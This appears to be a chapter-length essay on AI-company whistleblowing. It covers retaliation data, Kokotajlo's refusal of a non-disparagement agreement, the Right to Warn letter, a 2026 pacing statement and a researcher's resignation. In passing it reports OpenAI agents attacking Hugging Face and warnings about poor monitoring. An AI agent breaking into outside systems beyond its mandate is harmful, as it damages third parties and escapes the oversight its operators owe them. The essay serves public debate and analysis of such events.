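Famous cases can make retaliation look more certain than it is. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of corporate fraud, 82 per cent of the employees whose names became public said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. These employees had exposed serious fraud at large companies, often against the wishes of senior managers.

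Surveys also include people who reported smaller problems. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears US federal employees' appeals, surveyed federal staff. About a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats.

In surveys across industries by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, 44 per cent of American employees who had reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79 per cent said so in 2020. Retaliation is very unlikely to have almost doubled in three years, so the figure probably depends heavily on who answers and what they count as retaliation. In this survey, it can mean anything from being dismissed to being snubbed by a manager.

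All these figures are self-reported, and none is specific to AI companies. They suggest that the infrastructure engineer in the invented case should be prepared for some unpleasantness and could lose her job, but not that she probably would for telling her manager about a strange log entry.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, where he specialised in forecasting. He announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. OpenAI had asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and he had refused.

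The refusal put his vested equity at risk. On 11 May he wrote that it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. On those figures, his family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 without it.

Kokotajlo said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, although he wasn't sure yet what he would say. He wasn't trying to reveal a particular danger. In Hohfeld's terms, he was risking most of his family's wealth to keep a privilege. That privilege was only partial, because he remained under the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

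His comment spread widely online. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation in Vox of OpenAI's exit agreements, and the company contacted him within three hours. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. The company then removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and released former employees from theirs, except where the promise was mutual. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements let the company take back equity. Vox reported evidence that he and other senior leaders had approved those terms.

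AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed these agreements, so Kokotajlo's refusal probably helped many colleagues. Anthropic also dropped similar terms from its severance agreements that summer and said it would not enforce the old ones.

This is the clearest case of someone at an AI company speaking up and getting a result. It worked partly because OpenAI could fix the problem with a memo, without delaying any model. The agreement also depended on secrecy, and signers had to promise not to mention it, so one person who refused to sign and told the public what they stood to lose could do it a lot of damage.

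Kokotajlo couldn't have known he would keep his money. The law gave him little protection, and the company backed down only after press coverage. Few people would say he had a duty to risk 85 per cent of his family's wealth, and De George's theory wouldn't require it, since Kokotajlo had no good reason to expect success. His case also changed only what these companies chose to put in their contracts, so another AI company could still have offered its staff the same agreement.

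### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They said AI companies had important information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it with governments. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports their complaint that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

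They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism of risks, create an anonymous way to report concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that staff should use a proper anonymous process first if one existed.

The named signatories have done fairly well. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, so signing didn't shut them out of frontier companies. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, run research organisations.

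But we can learn little from this about the risk of criticising a current employer. Of the seven named signatories, only Nanda still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories included all four who still worked at OpenAI. They evidently thought using their names was too dangerous, and nobody can check whether they were right.

It is also hard to say what the letter changed. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline for staff and a Safety and Security Committee, but it had set up both before the letter came out. It had also already promised, in May, to drop the non-disparagement clauses, so the letter can't have caused any of these changes.

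The effect on lawmakers may have been greater. Senators wrote to Altman that summer, Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill the following May, and California passed SB 53 in September 2025. AIWI credits the affair, including Piper's reporting, with influencing both bills. SB 53 also built on an earlier California bill with whistleblower provisions, so the letter was at most one of several influences.

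### Whether numbers and seniority make speaking safer

In July 2026 a much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research.

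The site listed 1,171 employees at one point, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Signing an open letter should be safer when more people sign. Suppose OpenAI were willing to dismiss ten people over a letter. If only ten employees signed, all of them would lose their jobs. If 330 signed, each would face a risk of about 3 per cent, assuming the company chose at random. A real company would probably choose the organisers, or the people it could most easily replace.

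Senior signatories can also help protect junior ones. A company has more to lose by firing its chief scientist than by firing a junior engineer, and the engineer can point out that they both signed the same statement. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement from 1,134 AI staff (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The statement is therefore weak evidence that signing in large numbers would protect people whose employer disagreed with them.

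Even so, many signatories withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list made by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) on 28 July, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. About 35 per cent of Google's signatories were anonymous, compared with 24 per cent of Anthropic's and 18 per cent of OpenAI's and Meta's.

Fear of the employer doesn't explain this pattern well. Anthropic's staff were more likely to be anonymous than Meta's, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed and Meta declined to comment on the statement. Some people may have worried instead about strangers online, future employers or the government. Meta had only 62 signatories, and perhaps the most worried people there didn't sign at all.

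The statement may have made it easier to say something stronger. Seventy people added public comments, and some went well beyond the official text. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Saying this alone is much riskier than saying it under a statement that one's company has endorsed.

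Signing doesn't guarantee lasting protection, though. Korbak, Wang and Balesni all signed in July, and OpenAI dismissed them that autumn for reasons it said were unrelated to speaking out.

Attracting many signatories may also require a milder demand. Nanda had doubted that many employees would ask the world to shut down their own companies, but he signed this statement, which didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. A statement calling for an immediate halt would have attracted fewer signatories and put each of them at more risk.

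### The case against a coordinated slowdown

Critics responded quickly. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China. Other critics asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

The signatories' answer to this last question was that a company that stops alone may just fall behind a less careful one. That is a good reason not to stop for years, but a weaker one not to stop for a week or two, as OpenAI showed when it paused training by itself in September.

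Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in the Wall Street Journal on the same day as the statement, warning against an "extreme concentration of power" in AI (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI CEOs*). He accepted that governments might need to coordinate on special cases such as biological risks, but argued that wide access to open-source tools was a better answer to most dangers, including cyberattacks. The essay came out too soon to be much of a reply to the statement, which Meta's own chief scientist had signed.

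Zuckerberg was voicing a safety concern of his own. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the two camps as fearing different dangers. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, while Amodei and the statement's supporters feared that powerful abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Both dangers could be real. An institution strong enough to slow every AI company in the world would hold a lot of power, and the statement doesn't say who should control it.

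In September, after Amodei called for companies to slow down, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated approach. He wrote that every lab had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies already faced "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months for safety reasons without asking anyone else to do the same.

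Zuckerberg also argued that customers would keep AI companies honest because people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Customer pressure is a good reason to expect companies to fix agents that disobey their users, but a weak reason to expect them to protect strangers. The harm to Hugging Face didn't come from buying a bad OpenAI product, and the website owner in the invented case isn't a customer who could cancel a subscription.

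Huang said at a conference the same day that a company should pause if its product wasn't safe, but should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so it has a commercial interest in speed. Huang may still be right, but people who discount Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should discount his reassurance too.

### Coxon's resignation and what came before it

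Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

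His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day.

The earlier dates make it much less likely that one researcher changed the minds of two chief executives in less than a week.

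| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its agents were responsible |
| 28 July | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei has signed; Altman says on a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
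| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident involving Claude |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and Altman agrees |

Both men had therefore talked about slowing down at least six weeks before Coxon resigned. The attack on Hugging Face also came before the July statement, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The attack could have prompted the statement, the resignation and the chief executives' calls without any of these causing the others.

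Coxon probably still made some difference. In July the executives wanted governments to build the means to slow down later, and in September they said companies should slow down now. His resignation plausibly contributed to this change, since it attracted enormous attention and some of Anthropic's staff publicly agreed with him. But the companies also disclosed more incidents during those weeks. This is a guess, but the dates fit a modest role better than a decisive one. He may have affected the timing of Amodei and Altman's statements more than their beliefs.

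An earlier resignation supports the same conclusion. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He was much more senior than Coxon, but no chief executive called for a slowdown that week. By September 2026 the public had read about AI agents breaking into real companies, which made a warning like Coxon's easier to believe.

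### The warnings OpenAI reportedly dismissed

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had a specific complaint, and OpenAI could have dealt with it without waiting for a rival or a government to act.

Kokotajlo's complaint was specific, like the employees' request, but OpenAI could satisfy him without giving up much and was under pressure from the press. The employees' request threatened the schedule, and nobody outside the company knew about it.

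The public learned of the emails only when the New York Times reported them on 29 September, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. President Trump and six companies signed their safety accord the same day, but they must have planned the ceremony beforehand, so the article can't have prompted it. Lau and colleagues list both events in their review of a month in which disclosures, pledges and lawsuits came so close together that almost any of them could appear to have caused the next.

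California may still use the emails in its lawsuit. That is no comfort to Hugging Face, but it is a reason to put a warning in writing even when the recipient seems unlikely to act.

### The harm a warning can do

When the "Right to Warn" letter came out, OpenAI said it had to protect its technology from unauthorised disclosures that could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States. This is a serious objection to publishing a log file that shows how a company's network is laid out, but a weak one to the letter, the July statement or Coxon's posts, which expressed views about risk and didn't explain how to attack anything.

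Sometimes a leak can hurt the cause it seems to serve, as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed said of the press report about Astra.

False alarms are harder to judge when the warning is about a probability. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If the true figure is 10 per cent, this probably won't happen, and many people will then say he was wrong even though his estimate was close. People who give such warnings can protect their credibility by also making smaller predictions that others can check sooner, such as which safeguard will fail first.

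Speaking publicly can also damage trust inside a company, and managers who no longer trust their staff will tell them less. Staff also lose trust when a company dismisses people who raised concerns, even if it dismissed them for another reason. The damage is probably smallest when employees know in advance what they may say and to whom.

Finally, a warning can help a competitor. If public pressure slows only the company whose staff speak most freely, a company whose staff are more afraid to speak gains an advantage. Slowing every company equally avoids this, but may preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

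David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, responds to that suspicion in Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He says the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them rather than government approval. A company that followed his advice would seem more sincere, but if its rivals kept going, it would give up its lead without making the world much safer.

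### How to find out which kind of speech works

The warnings people hear about are a misleading sample. If an engineer tells her manager about a fault and he fixes it that afternoon, no newspaper reports it. The emails at OpenAI became news because they failed. Anyone who judges by the news will therefore think internal warnings are useless and public ones powerful, even if the opposite is true.

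A fair comparison would have to start with a full record of safety concerns. Companies could record each concern, how serious it seemed, what they did about it and how long that took, and let an outside evaluator check a random sample. The evaluator could then calculate how often serious concerns led to changes, and whether that rate differed when an employee went to the board or a regulator. California's yearly summaries will help a little from 2027, but they will cover only reports that reach the state.

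To measure how speaking up affects careers, researchers could spend several years tracking people who had raised concerns and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of colleagues in similar jobs. They would need to include people who stayed anonymous, perhaps through a survey run by someone other than the employer. If people who used the internal line did as well as their colleagues, a company could show frightened staff the figures. If they did worse, nobody should tell employees that they have a duty to use it until the company has fixed the problem.

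Resigning is harder to study because the people who do it differ from those who stay. Researchers could still compare a team's safety work after someone leaves in protest with its safety work after an ordinary departure. They should also ask how quickly a former employee's knowledge goes out of date. Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified to the US Senate that September. In 2026, a researcher who had been away for seven months might know very little about her old company's newest models.

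The best evidence of what public warnings change would be documents written at the time. August drafts of Amodei's essay would show that Coxon's resignation didn't prompt it, though the resignation could still have hurried him into publishing. California's lawsuit may also reveal some of OpenAI's internal messages. Coxon's resignation mattered more than the earlier dates suggest if executives spent the days after 8 September discussing him, and less if they were still discussing Hugging Face.
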